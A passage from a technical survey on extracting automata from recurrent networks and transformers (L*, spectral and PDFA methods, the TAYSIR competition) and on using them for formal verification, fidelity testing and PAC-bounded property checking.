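| 8 | protein sequences | no useful automaton | 32.7% |
| 9 | artificial context-free language | about 200 | 0.75% |
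| 10 | artificial context-free language | about 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 11 | protein sequences | about 500 | 0.84% |

These error rates come from the organisers. Several are a hundred times too small in the winners' report because it labels fractions as percentages without converting them.

The organisers also ran a k-means extraction for comparison, and its error on tasks 2 to 6 was about 50%. This figure makes k-means look worse than it is, because they had left out the networks on which it worked perfectly.

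Near-zero error on the test strings did not prove that an automaton matched the network. On task 6, the winners' 18-state automaton made slightly more errors than the two-state automaton that the runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), reported in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*. Stronger testing then showed that the 18-state automaton was also wrong and led to a substantially larger one. On task 2, an eight-state automaton made no errors on the competition's test strings, but stronger testing led to a ten-state one. A test set that fails to distinguish such automata is not enough to prove that a network never accepts a certain kind of string.

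The networks in tasks 9 to 11 did not behave like small automata, and on these tasks the runners-up did worse than the winners with far larger models. On task 9, Mayr and colleagues ran L* for 18 hours and made about five million membership queries. Their automaton had about 33,700 states and an error of 3.1%, while the winners' had about 200 states and an error of 0.75%. One likely reason is that the winners, Muškardin and colleagues, included the validation strings among their tests, so their counterexamples resembled the strings the organisers would use for scoring.

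The winners' 0.75% error needs a baseline for comparison. On this task, the k-means error was 92.7% and another team's was 7.3%. These errors add up to 100%, which suggests that one model accepted every string and the other rejected every string. If so, a model that ignores its input would agree with the network about 93% of the time. The network itself classified only 64% of its test strings correctly, so the winners closely copied a poor network.

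On task 8, Mayr and colleagues found that their automata got worse the longer they ran the extraction. They submitted an automaton that rejects every input, and no team did noticeably better.

The transformer in task 7 was tiny, with one layer and vectors of 12 numbers, and both teams matched it perfectly with two-state automata. Mayr and colleagues used 129 membership queries, one for the empty string and one for each of the 64 symbols from each of the two states. A two-state table for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 200,001 queries. The result shows that queries can extract an automaton from a transformer, but success on a task that two states can solve is weak evidence about larger tasks.

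### Nested brackets

A DFA needs more states for every extra level of nesting, but a grammar can describe all levels with a few rules. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract such grammars from transformers using only queries. They start from VPL*, a 2021 method for recurrent networks that adapts L* to languages in which certain symbols always open a level and others always close one. To use it on a transformer, they replace its search through hidden states with random sampling.

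VPL*'s grammars can only describe balanced strings, so when the learning algorithm queries an unbalanced one, the program rejects it without running the network. Da Silva and Yovine therefore built a version that runs the network on those strings too. They tested both versions on a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. VPL* returned the correct two-rule grammar. The new version made 12,001 queries on unbalanced strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones.

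That share is not an estimate for unbalanced strings in general, because the algorithm chose its queries based on earlier answers. But a single unbalanced string that the transformer accepts shows that the two-rule grammar does not describe it. A program that checked the grammar would still report that every accepted string is balanced, because the grammar can generate only balanced strings, whatever the transformer does.

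## Extracting a model that carries probabilities

A model checker cannot evaluate a PCTL query such as `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` on a DFA, because the query requires the probability of every step and a DFA records only where each symbol leads. The DFA has the same transition whether the network writes an unsafe word after a certain prefix once in ten texts or once in a million. The extraction therefore has to recover the transition probabilities as well as the states.

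### Weighted automata and PDFAs

Suppose a small language model writes strings of a's and b's with the following probabilities.

| State | Writes a | Writes b | Ends the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ (initial) | 0.5, moves to q₂ | 0.3, stays in q₁ | 0.2 |
| q₂ | 0.1, stays in q₂ | 0.6, moves to q₁ | 0.3 |

This is a PDFA. Each state's next-symbol distribution includes the end of the string as an option. The probability of "ab" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06.

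A weighted automaton does this calculation with matrices. It has an initial vector α and a final vector β, each with one entry per state, and a matrix M for each symbol. The weight of "ab" is α M_a M_b β. In the example, α is (1, 0), β is (0.2, 0.3), and the entry of M_a in row i and column j is the probability of writing a in state i and moving to state j. Multiplying α by M_a gives (0, 0.5), multiplying that by M_b gives (0.3, 0), and multiplying by β gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 again.

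The entries can be any real numbers. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) gives a three-state example in which "ba" has weight 21. After "ba" the vector is (50, −14, 7), so the automaton is in a weighted mixture of its states. A PDFA is the special case in which the vector always has a single non-zero entry and the weights leaving each state form a probability distribution.

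### The spectral method

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extract a weighted automaton from a network's outputs alone. They arrange the outputs in a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the network's output for the prefix followed by the suffix. Part of the matrix for the small language model looks like this.

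| Prefix | ε | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

The row for b is 0.3 times the row for ε, because b leads back to the initial state. The row for a is not a multiple of either. Every other row is a linear combination of the rows for ε and a, so the matrix has rank 2. According to a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank. The rank is therefore the counterpart of the number of Nerode classes for a DFA.

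The full matrix is infinite, so the method works with a finite block of it.

1. Sample some strings, and collect their prefixes and suffixes.
2. Run the network on each prefix followed by each suffix to fill a matrix H. For each symbol σ, fill another matrix H_σ with the outputs for prefix, σ and suffix.
3. Choose a number of states r, and use singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, to approximate H by a product PS of rank r.
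4. Compute the transition matrix of each symbol as P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The row for the empty prefix gives the initial vector, and the column for the empty suffix gives the final one.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRU networks they had trained on 48 artificial problems from the PAutomaC competition. The alphabets had 4 to 23 symbols, and the machines that generated the strings had 6 to 73 states. On all but two problems, the automaton's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a set of strings) was close to the network's.

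They also compared the five symbols that each model ranked as most likely to come next, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement. The best score was above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 problems listed for the competition's test strings, but below 0.6 on six. On one of those six, the ranking score was only 0.57 even though the two models' perplexities differed by about 0.1%. The automaton whose perplexity was that close gave 41% of the test strings a negative weight.

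Ayache and colleagues replaced negative weights with 10⁻³⁰ when computing perplexity. They argue that strings with negative weights must be extremely unlikely under the network, since otherwise the perplexity would have soared, and that treating them as impossible is a good approximation. That may be reasonable for prediction, but in verification the unsafe strings are often the unlikely ones, and many individually very unlikely strings can together have a substantial probability.

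The method also needs one matrix per symbol. With 800 prefixes and 800 suffixes, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would mean filling about 64 billion entries.

### Using regression to find counterexamples

The spectral method fixes its prefixes and suffixes in advance and has no step for checking whether they were enough. Okudono and colleagues instead use Balle and Mohri's weighted version of L*, which adds rows and columns when it receives a counterexample. Its table is a block of the Hankel matrix, which is closed when every one-symbol extension of a row is approximately a combination of existing rows.

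Finding counterexamples, strings on which the network's and the automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05, is again the hard part. For DFAs, Weiss and colleagues had divided the hidden states into cells. A weighted automaton has a vector in place of a current state, so Okudono and colleagues use regression to learn a function that predicts this vector from the network's hidden state. The program first tests strings whose predicted vectors are far from those already tested, and it stops extending a string once it has tested more than M others with nearby vectors.

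Okudono and colleagues trained LSTM networks to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, alphabets of 4 to 15 symbols and outputs between 0 and 1. With M = 5, the mean squared error was 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. A plain search through strings in order of length did equally well in about the same time, with a mean squared error of 0.00042. The regression helped when the training strings excluded certain patterns, and the version with M = 2 was then the most accurate. They suggest that networks behave unpredictably on strings unlike their training data, so counterexamples found among such strings may do more harm than good.

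The extracted automata usually had a few times as many states as the originals and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. On a weighted version of balanced parentheses, the automata handled one level of nesting with M = 5 and two with M = 15.

In these experiments the network outputs a score for the whole string, such as the strength of sentiment in a review. The scores of all strings need not add up to 1, so even an automaton that reproduced them exactly would not describe a random process that a model checker could analyse.

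### Learning a PDFA within a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to return a PDFA. Each entry in the algorithm's table is the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. The table doesn't use whole-string probabilities because they are close to zero for all long strings, which would make those strings look alike.

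A recurrent network may give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, in which case comparing rows exactly would produce new states forever. The algorithm therefore treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t.

This relation is not an equivalence, because it is not transitive. With t = 0.06, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.55, and 0.55 matches 0.60, but 0.50 does not match 0.60. The prefix with 0.55 could share a state with either of the others, and the definition does not specify which. Weiss and colleagues first cluster the rows, then split clusters until all rows in each cluster match one another and each symbol leads from a cluster to only one cluster. Each cluster becomes a state, and its distribution is an average of the network's distributions for the prefixes in it, weighted by how likely those prefixes are. An average of distributions is also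 a distribution, so the result is always a valid PDFA.

The algorithm also guarantees, even if it is stopped early, that after every prefix in the table, the PDFA gives each next symbol a probability within t of the network's.

The tolerance t is less useful for verification because it applies to each symbol's probability separately. Suppose one distribution gives 0.1 to each of ten symbols, and another gives 0.1 to each of ten different symbols. No single probability differs by more than 0.1, so the two match at t = 0.1, although they never produce the same symbol. Their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. A fixed t guarantees less as the vocabulary grows.

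A threshold also keeps the table small. In most runs, the algorithm did not add a prefix to the table if its last symbol had a probability below 0.01. The PDFA still records the rare symbol's probability, but after that symbol it moves to the best-matching existing state. If an unsafe text usually begins with an unlikely word, the extraction never examines what follows that word.

Weiss and colleagues extracted PDFAs from two-layer LSTM networks with hidden sizes of 20 to 100. They compared these PDFAs with models from spectral extraction and with n-gram models. The n-gram models predicted the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols, using counts from text that the network had generated. The table shows, for some of the tasks, the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network disagreed on the most likely next symbol.

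| Task | Symbols | PDFA states | PDFA | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-state cycle | 2 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Five-state cycle | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| SPiCe 2 (artificial) | 10 | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 3 (artificial) | 10 | 675 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs, by letter) | 33 | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

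The cycles move through their states whatever the input, so predicting the next symbol requires knowing the position in the string. An n-gram has no access to this, while the PDFA recovered the structure exactly. SPiCe is a prediction competition with ten of the tasks in the study, and on seven of those, including the verbs, n-grams did better than the PDFA. (On one of the seven, SPiCe 0, that holds only for the ranking of the five likeliest symbols.)

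A likely reason is that the extraction had merged almost no prefixes under the tolerance before it stopped. Weiss and colleagues limited the table to 5,000 prefixes, and on these seven tasks the PDFA had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so almost every prefix had become its own state.

The opposite happened on SPiCe 1, which has 20 symbols. With t = 0.1, the sampled equivalence query accepted a PDFA with a single state, which disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no threshold for rare symbols, the PDFA had 152 states and disagreed 9.3% of the time.

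The n-gram's success is useful to someone who needs a Markov chain, because an n-gram is also a PDFA whose states are the possible values of the last n − 1 symbols. The best n-gram on the verbs had 186,601 table entries, which is a lot for a person to read but not for a model checker to process.

### Replacing the tolerance with a congruence

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) shows that the number of states in the learned automaton can depend on an arbitrary choice of grouping. In one example, a PDFA has three states that generate the symbol *a* with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The tolerance is 0.15, so 0.5 can be grouped with either 0.4 or 0.6, but not both. If the learner groups 0.5 with 0.6, it can merge two states. If it groups 0.5 with 0.4, all three remain, because the grouped states lead to states in different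 groups.

In another example, the probability of writing another a is 0.4 at certain lengths and 0.6 at all others, and the lengths with 0.4 grow further apart. A one-state PDFA that always uses 0.5 stays within the tolerance everywhere. But for any two of the lengths with 0.4, some continuation brings one to 0.4 again and the other to 0.6, which differ by more than the tolerance. Any finite grouping must therefore put some of these prefixes together, so a learner that only groups prefixes that stay within the tolerance of each other never finds the one-state PDFA.

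An equivalence between distributions removes the ambiguity. In *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two distributions as equivalent if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. Two prefixes share a state if their distributions are equivalent after every continuation. This is Nerode equivalence with intervals in place of yes-or-no answers. It is a congruence, meaning that equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol is added to both. Each prefix belongs to exactly one class, and there is a unique smallest set of states. If that set is finite, the algorithm terminates.

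Dividing probabilities into intervals often produces more states than using a tolerance, because it separates values on either side of a boundary however close they are. To ensure that no probability within a class differs by more than t, the number of intervals κ must be at least 1/t. For t = 0.06, this requires 17 intervals, which place 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 in three different classes, although a tolerance could have merged two of them.

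Mayr and colleagues measured the effect on an LSTM network trained on 1,400 short DNA sequences. With ten intervals, the PDFA had 811 states. They also tried coarser equivalences. Treating distributions as equal when they rank the symbols in the same order gave 299 states, and requiring only the same most likely symbol gave 79. The smallest PDFA, with 54 states, recorded only whether A and T together were at least as likely as G and C.

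These smaller automata are suited to narrower questions. Two prefixes with the same most likely symbol may give it probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, but the merged state keeps only one of the two distributions. A model checker would accept the 79-state PDFA and return a probability, but nothing in the construction guarantees that it is close to the network's. Of the four, only the version with intervals limits the error in each probability, here to 0.1.

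On a network with 30 symbols, trained on logs from a distributed file system, none of the extractions finished within 10,000 seconds. The PDFA with three intervals had 660 states and disagreed with the network on 3% of test logs. The one with five intervals had 3,014 states and disagreed on 80%, apparently largely because its extraction was further from finished when time ran out. But three intervals treat 0.01 and 0.33 as the same probability, so the more accurate PDFA is of little use for checking a requirement such as "at most 0.01".

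Mayr and colleagues also tried two transformers that predict web requests character by character, the larger with 6.5 million parameters. After 12,000 seconds, the extracted PDFAs still had high error rates. Comparing the two transformers directly took only 60 seconds and showed that they disagreed on the most likely first character.

Software that restricts a language model's output, for instance to digits, also complicates extraction because it gives some symbols probability zero. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) defines a congruence whose PDFA leaves out zero-probability transitions, and applies it to text from GPT-2.

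### Natural language

Vocabularies of whole words make all of these methods harder. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) write in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* that query learning does not scale to such networks. Methods that group hidden states and then assemble an automaton from the observed transitions do scale, but lose precision. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this loss to transitions that never occur in the data and to the automaton losing track of context. With 100 states and 10,000 words, there are a million combinations of state and word, and most words are rare, so many combinations never occur in the data.

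The method fills in missing transitions by an empirical rule and adjusts the matrices to retain more context. It was more precise than earlier methods on two natural-language datasets. For verification, the filled-in transitions need separate treatment because they are guesses rather than recorded behavior of the network.

### From the extracted model to a Markov chain

A PDFA becomes a Markov chain almost directly. Each state of the PDFA becomes a state of the chain, and one more state represents the end of the string. The probability of moving from q to q′ is the sum of the probabilities of all symbols that lead from q to q′.

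This step discards the symbols, which the property may mention. To keep track of them, one runs a small DFA for the property alongside the PDFA and uses pairs of states. Suppose the small language model from the start must not write "aa". Let x be the probability that "aa" ever appears starting from q₁, and y the same from q₂, which the model enters only by writing an a. Then

x = 0.3x + 0.5y and y = 0.1 + 0.6x,

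which gives x = 0.125. One string in eight contains "aa".

A weighted automaton generally cannot go through this conversion, even when it is exactly right. If we replace α by (1, −1), β by (0.5, 0.3), M_a by the matrix with rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.1), and M_b by the matrix with rows (0.9, −0.9) and (0.6, −0.6), every string keeps its weight, and "ab" still has 0.06. But −0.9 cannot be the probability of a step, so there is no chain for PRISM or Storm to check. The spectral method can return such matrices because its factorisation does not prevent negative entries. When the approximation is imperfect, the strings can also have negative weights, or weights that do not add up to 1.

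Ayache and colleagues replace negative weights with a tiny positive number, which lets them compute a perplexity but does not make the weights sum to 1. Weiss and colleagues mention a more principled repair, quadratic weighted automata, which square the weights so that none is negative. Dividing by the total then gives a distribution, but the matrices may still contain negative entries. To obtain a chain, one would have to compute the next-symbol probabilities after each prefix and build a tree of prefixes up to a fixed length. This would give up the small number of states that was the reason for extracting an automaton.

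It is usually simpler to extract a PDFA from the start. This is possible even if the network supplies only whole-string probabilities, which is the setting of *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024).

If time runs out before the PDFA is complete, the algorithm of Weiss and colleagues sends each missing transition to the best-matching state, and the model checker treats that guess like any other transition. Mayr and colleagues instead send missing transitions to a state labelled "unknown". One can then check the property twice, counting the unknown state once as safe and once as unsafe. The missing transitions hardly matter if the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.03, but the extraction has to run for longer if they are 0.02 and 0.9.

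## Testing the match and checking properties on recurrent networks

A checker's verdict on an extracted model applies to the network only if the model matches the network, so one has to test the match first. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of test strings on which the model and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the share of test strings on which a classifier gives the correct answer for its task. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other.

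Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, measured both accuracy and agreement with the network for the Tomita grammars. One of their LSTM networks, trained on the fifth grammar (an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s), classified only 74.5% of test strings correctly. The model they extracted from it was correct on 74.9% of the strings and agreed with the network on 99.3%. A faithful copy has to reproduce the network's mistakes, so the extracted model's low accuracy is not a flaw.

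But a model that ignores its input might have scored almost as well, as on task 9 of the TAYSIR competition. Only about a quarter of random strings of mixed lengths satisfy the fifth grammar, so a network with 74.5% accuracy may have learned little more than to reject every string.

This problem gets worse when the network accepts very few strings. The first Tomita grammar allows only one of the 32,768 strings of length 15, so an automaton that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on all but that one. Reporting agreement separately for the strings the network accepts and those it rejects can expose this.

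The length of the test strings matters too. The network that Wang and colleagues trained to reject 000 agreed with its automaton on short strings but on almost no long ones. *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) draws test strings letter by letter and stops at each point with a fixed probability p, so the average length is 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the average is nine letters, and only 0.5% of the strings have 50 letters or more. An automaton that was wrong about all of those long strings could still agree with the network on 99.5% of the test strings.

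The test strings should resemble the ones the network will receive in use, and a fidelity score means little without a description of how the strings were sampled. For a model that outputs probabilities, agreement on labels is not enough, and a later section derives the error bounds it needs.

### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

It would be better to know that the automaton and the network agree on all strings. A program can check this for two DFAs in polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes, but no program can check it in general for a network and an automaton.

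Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved this for recurrent language models with one hidden layer, exact rational weights, and ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Their proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program in its hidden state if its numbers can have unlimited precision.

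1. Take a PDFA with one state and one symbol, a. At each step it writes another a with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2.
2. Build a network that gives the same probabilities while it simulates some program. One hidden unit stays at 0 as long as the program runs and changes to 1 when the program halts.
3. Connect this unit to the output, so that the probabilities move away from 1/2 if the program ever halts.

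The network and the PDFA are equivalent exactly when the program never halts. A general equivalence test would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

No program can compute a distance between the two models in general either, because any such distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent. A program also cannot always decide whether the network gives a probability of at least c to some string that a given DFA accepts. This is already a simple verification question when the DFA accepts the unsafe strings.

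In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) had proved that, for the same kind of network, no program can decide whether two networks are equivalent, or whether the probabilities a network gives to all finite strings add up to 1. The sum is less than 1 if there is some chance that the network will generate symbols forever. A network whose probabilities add up to 1 is called consistent, and some questions become decidable for consistent networks.

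| Question | Network | Answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it equal a given PDFA on all strings? | one ReLU layer, unlimited precision | undecidable | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
| Does it equal the PDFA on strings of up to m symbols? | one ReLU layer, unlimited precision | EXP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
| Does any string have a probability above c? | one ReLU layer, unlimited precision | undecidable | Chen and colleagues |
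| Does any string have a probability above c? | the same, but consistent | decidable | Chen and colleagues |
| Does any string of polynomial length have a probability above c? | the same, but consistent | NP-complete | Chen and colleagues |
| Do the network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on any string? | consistent, any computable activation | decidable | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
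| Do they differ by more than c on any string up to a fixed length? | consistent, including LSTMs, GRUs and limited precision | NP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |

The decidable comparison with an automaton works by listing strings until both models have assigned more than 1 − c of their probability to the listed strings. Every remaining string then has a probability below c in both models, so the two cannot differ by more than c on it.

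This distance is a poor basis for verification because two models that never generate the same string can still assign nearly the same probability to every string. A tolerance on each symbol's probability has the same problem.

Some of these results are less discouraging than they sound. The EXP-hardness proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only m + 1 strings of up to m symbols. Checking them all counts as exponential because m is exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it. In the NP-hardness proof for distances, the network ignores its input, and the difficulty comes from an automaton that can take several paths for the same string. This proof would also work for a transformer, but it does not show that comparing a network with a PDFA is hard.

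Real networks also have limited precision and therefore finitely many hidden states, so the undecidability results do not strictly apply to them. This helps little in practice, because a network with 100 units of 32 bits each could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, far too many to enumerate.

### The PAC test

Since an exact test is infeasible, many extraction programs answer equivalence queries by sampling strings. The user chooses a distribution over strings, a maximum disagreement rate ε and a maximum failure probability δ. The test must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of that distribution.

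Suppose a hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than ε. One random string misses the disagreement with probability less than 1 − ε, so m independent strings all miss it with probability less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

L* may propose many hypotheses, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. The i-th query therefore gets only δ/2^i of the total risk. These shares add up to at most δ, however many queries L* makes. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2^i and solving for m gives

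m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

The program draws this many strings and accepts the hypothesis if none of them reveals a disagreement.

| ε and δ | Strings for the first query | Strings for the tenth query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 530 | 1,154 |
| 0.001 | 7,601 | 13,840 |
| 0.0001 | 99,035 | 161,419 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the alphabet. Extra confidence requires relatively few additional strings. At ε = 0.001, lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 6,900 strings per query, while lowering ε by the same factor would multiply the number of strings per query by a thousand.

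The test can miss errors whose total probability is below ε. If the network wrongly accepts a set of strings with a total probability of one in 10,000, the first query at ε = δ = 0.001 misses all of them 47% of the time. At one in 100,000, it misses them 93% of the time. When it misses them, the hypothesis passes, and the guarantee is still correct because the disagreement is below ε. These probabilities also depend on the chosen distribution. Strings that are rare in it may be common in use, and an attacker can send them on purpose.

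The guarantee also requires the hypothesis to pass its test, which may never happen if the network does not behave like a finite automaton. The partition-based check of Weiss and colleagues gives no such bound at all. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a version of L* that stops at a maximum number of states, even if the last sample still contained k disagreements. They prove a weaker bound for this case, in which ε gives way to

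(εm + ln C(m, k)) / (m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings from m, and m is the sample size that gives the largest value. With ε = δ = 0.001, ten disagreements raise the bound from 0.1% to about 1.1%. In one of their experiments they asked for 0.1%, and the bound they could actually guarantee averaged 23%.

### Checking after extraction or during it

To check a property, Khmelnitsky and colleagues write it as a DFA that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. The DFA does not have to describe the whole task. For a network that recognises XML documents, it could require only that every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it. The network satisfies the property if it accepts no string that the DFA rejects.

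Comparing an extracted automaton with the property is quick when both are DFAs, but the result may not hold for the network. A string that violates the property in the automaton may be a false alarm, because the network may reject it. Even if the automaton has no violations, the network may have some where the two disagree.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead check the property while L* is still learning. They call this property-directed verification. It works as follows.

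1. L* proposes a hypothesis, and the program compares it with the property.
2. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the program reports a real violation and stops. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* uses it to refine the hypothesis.
3. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, the program draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L* uses any such string for refinement. If there is none, the program reports that the property holds, up to ε and δ.

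The idea comes from black-box checking, a 2002 method for testing systems whose inner workings are unknown. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) explains the advantage of trying a suspected violation on the real system before starting a long random test. The trial takes a single run and can refute the hypothesis.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three procedures on LSTM networks trained on 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They checked 138 properties with ε = δ = 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes each. In plain sampling, the program draws random strings and checks whether the network accepts a forbidden one.

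| Procedure | Properties with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating string | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting first was by far the worst choice. Its automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, and much of the effort went into behaviour irrelevant to the property.

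Plain sampling found violations of at least 13 properties for which the property-directed method found none. One reason may be that the formula used for plain sampling permits about 16.6 million strings, whereas the first random test in the property-directed method uses about 16,600. The property-directed method is faster and good at finding errors, but someone who wants to rely on a finding of no violations should sample for longer afterwards.

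An automaton can also show that an error is part of a pattern, which would be hard to see from a long random string. One violating string was "abcee", and its first four letters formed a loop in the hypothesis automaton. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated "abce" up to 100 times before the final e, the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such repeating errors for 81 of the 109 violations.

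They also tested seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, which could help trace infections. The property required each person in a chain to have met the next one at some time. All three procedures found violations in every network, although the networks had an average test accuracy of about 99%. The property-directed method took 0.4 seconds on average and returned chains of two people. Extraction took 11 minutes. Sampling was fast but returned chains of up to 71 people.

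The same method can test robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the network's classification. The strings that can be made from one string with at most a given number of changes form a regular language, so a DFA can describe them. On two simple languages, the property-directed method took 16 seconds on average and sampling took 24. Every network passed, so this experiment measured speed but did not show whether the method would find a failure.

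Robustness can also be verified without an automaton. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, bound the values that each hidden unit can take when the input varies within a small range. Approximation errors build up over time steps, so the program splits the ranges at the steps that matter most. A successful check covers every input in the small range around a single input, with no residual ε, but does not cover inputs outside it.

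### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of strings that the network accepts and the property forbids, instead of building a model of the whole network. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network on the string and checks the string against the property. It answers yes if the network accepts the string and the property forbids it. The property can be anything that classifies strings, including a grammar with unlimited nesting or another network.

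If the learned automaton accepts any string, the property is certainly false. An accepting state can only come from a positive entry in L*'s table, and each positive entry is a string on which the network violated the property when tested. If the automaton accepts no strings and passes the PAC test, violations make up at most ε of the distribution, with confidence 1 − δ.

The table gives results for five LSTM networks at the strictest settings that Mayr and colleagues tried. The last column gives the time needed to extract an automaton of the network itself.

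| Network | Property | ε | Learning the violations | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | accepted strings are balanced | 0.00005 | none found, 1.4 s | 12 s |
| Cruise control | no braking without accelerating since the last time | 0.0001 | none found, 0.5 s | over 200 s |
| Online shop | no purchase with an empty basket | 0.0001 | first violation after 2.6 s | 31 s |
| File-system logs | logs with unfamiliar message types count as abnormal | 0.001 | first violation after 1.3 s | not given |
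| DNA sequences | accepted sequences contain a TATA box, a short region rich in A and T | 0.0001 | none found, 868 s | never finished |

The cruise-control network shows that extraction can be misleading. With looser settings, seven of ten extractions finished, and five of the resulting automata violated the property, but all five violations appear to have been false alarms. The network rejected every violating string that the model checker produced. Mayr and colleagues then drew two million more strings for each of these automata and found none that confirmed the violation.

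The training data for the online shop deliberately included faulty sequences, and the method found that the network had learned them. Learning the full automaton of violations took about three minutes, longer than extracting the network's own automaton, but it showed a pattern in which a customer could open a session, list the products and pay without putting anything in the basket.

Nobody planted the errors in the log classifier. In a test on 33,600 logs, it had never classified an abnormal log as normal. Yet it accepted some logs with message types that never occurred in the normal logs it was trained on. The test set had not included examples that exposed this error.

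A result of "none found" deserves no more confidence than the same result from plain random testing. L* starts with an empty automaton, and any string that refutes it is a real violation, so the final automaton can be empty only if the first random test found nothing. L* contributes only after a violation is found. The property-directed method learns more from its samples because it also refines the hypothesis when a string is harmless but unexpected.

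For example, a network trained to recognize balanced strings with two kinds of brackets had a validation accuracy of 99.6% but accepted some unbalanced strings. Mayr and colleagues ran the method on it five times with ε = δ = 0.005. Their reported averages imply that four runs ended almost immediately without finding a violation and the other found one. Those four results were consistent with the guarantee because violations were rare, but an engineer who ran the method once would probably have believed that the network was correct.

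A clean result can also be nearly uninformative. Only strings the network accepts can count as violations, so a network that rejects almost every random string will pass, regardless of how it handles realistic inputs.

Two networks can be checked against each other in the same way. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar and another on part of that grammar's language. Both passed when checked against the grammar. But when the program learned the set of strings on which the networks disagreed, one difference it found was that the second network rejected the empty string.

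### Markov abstractions for explanation and monitoring

The properties so far allow only a yes or a no for each string. Other researchers built probabilistic models from recurrent networks, mostly to explain decisions or to recognise suspicious inputs. DeepStellar (2019) divides the hidden states into intervals and treats the resulting cells as the states of a Markov chain. *DeepSeer* (2023) reports that this was effective for testing and repairing networks and for detecting adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool the network. *DeepSeer* uses clusters instead of intervals, and its model helps people find a network's errors.

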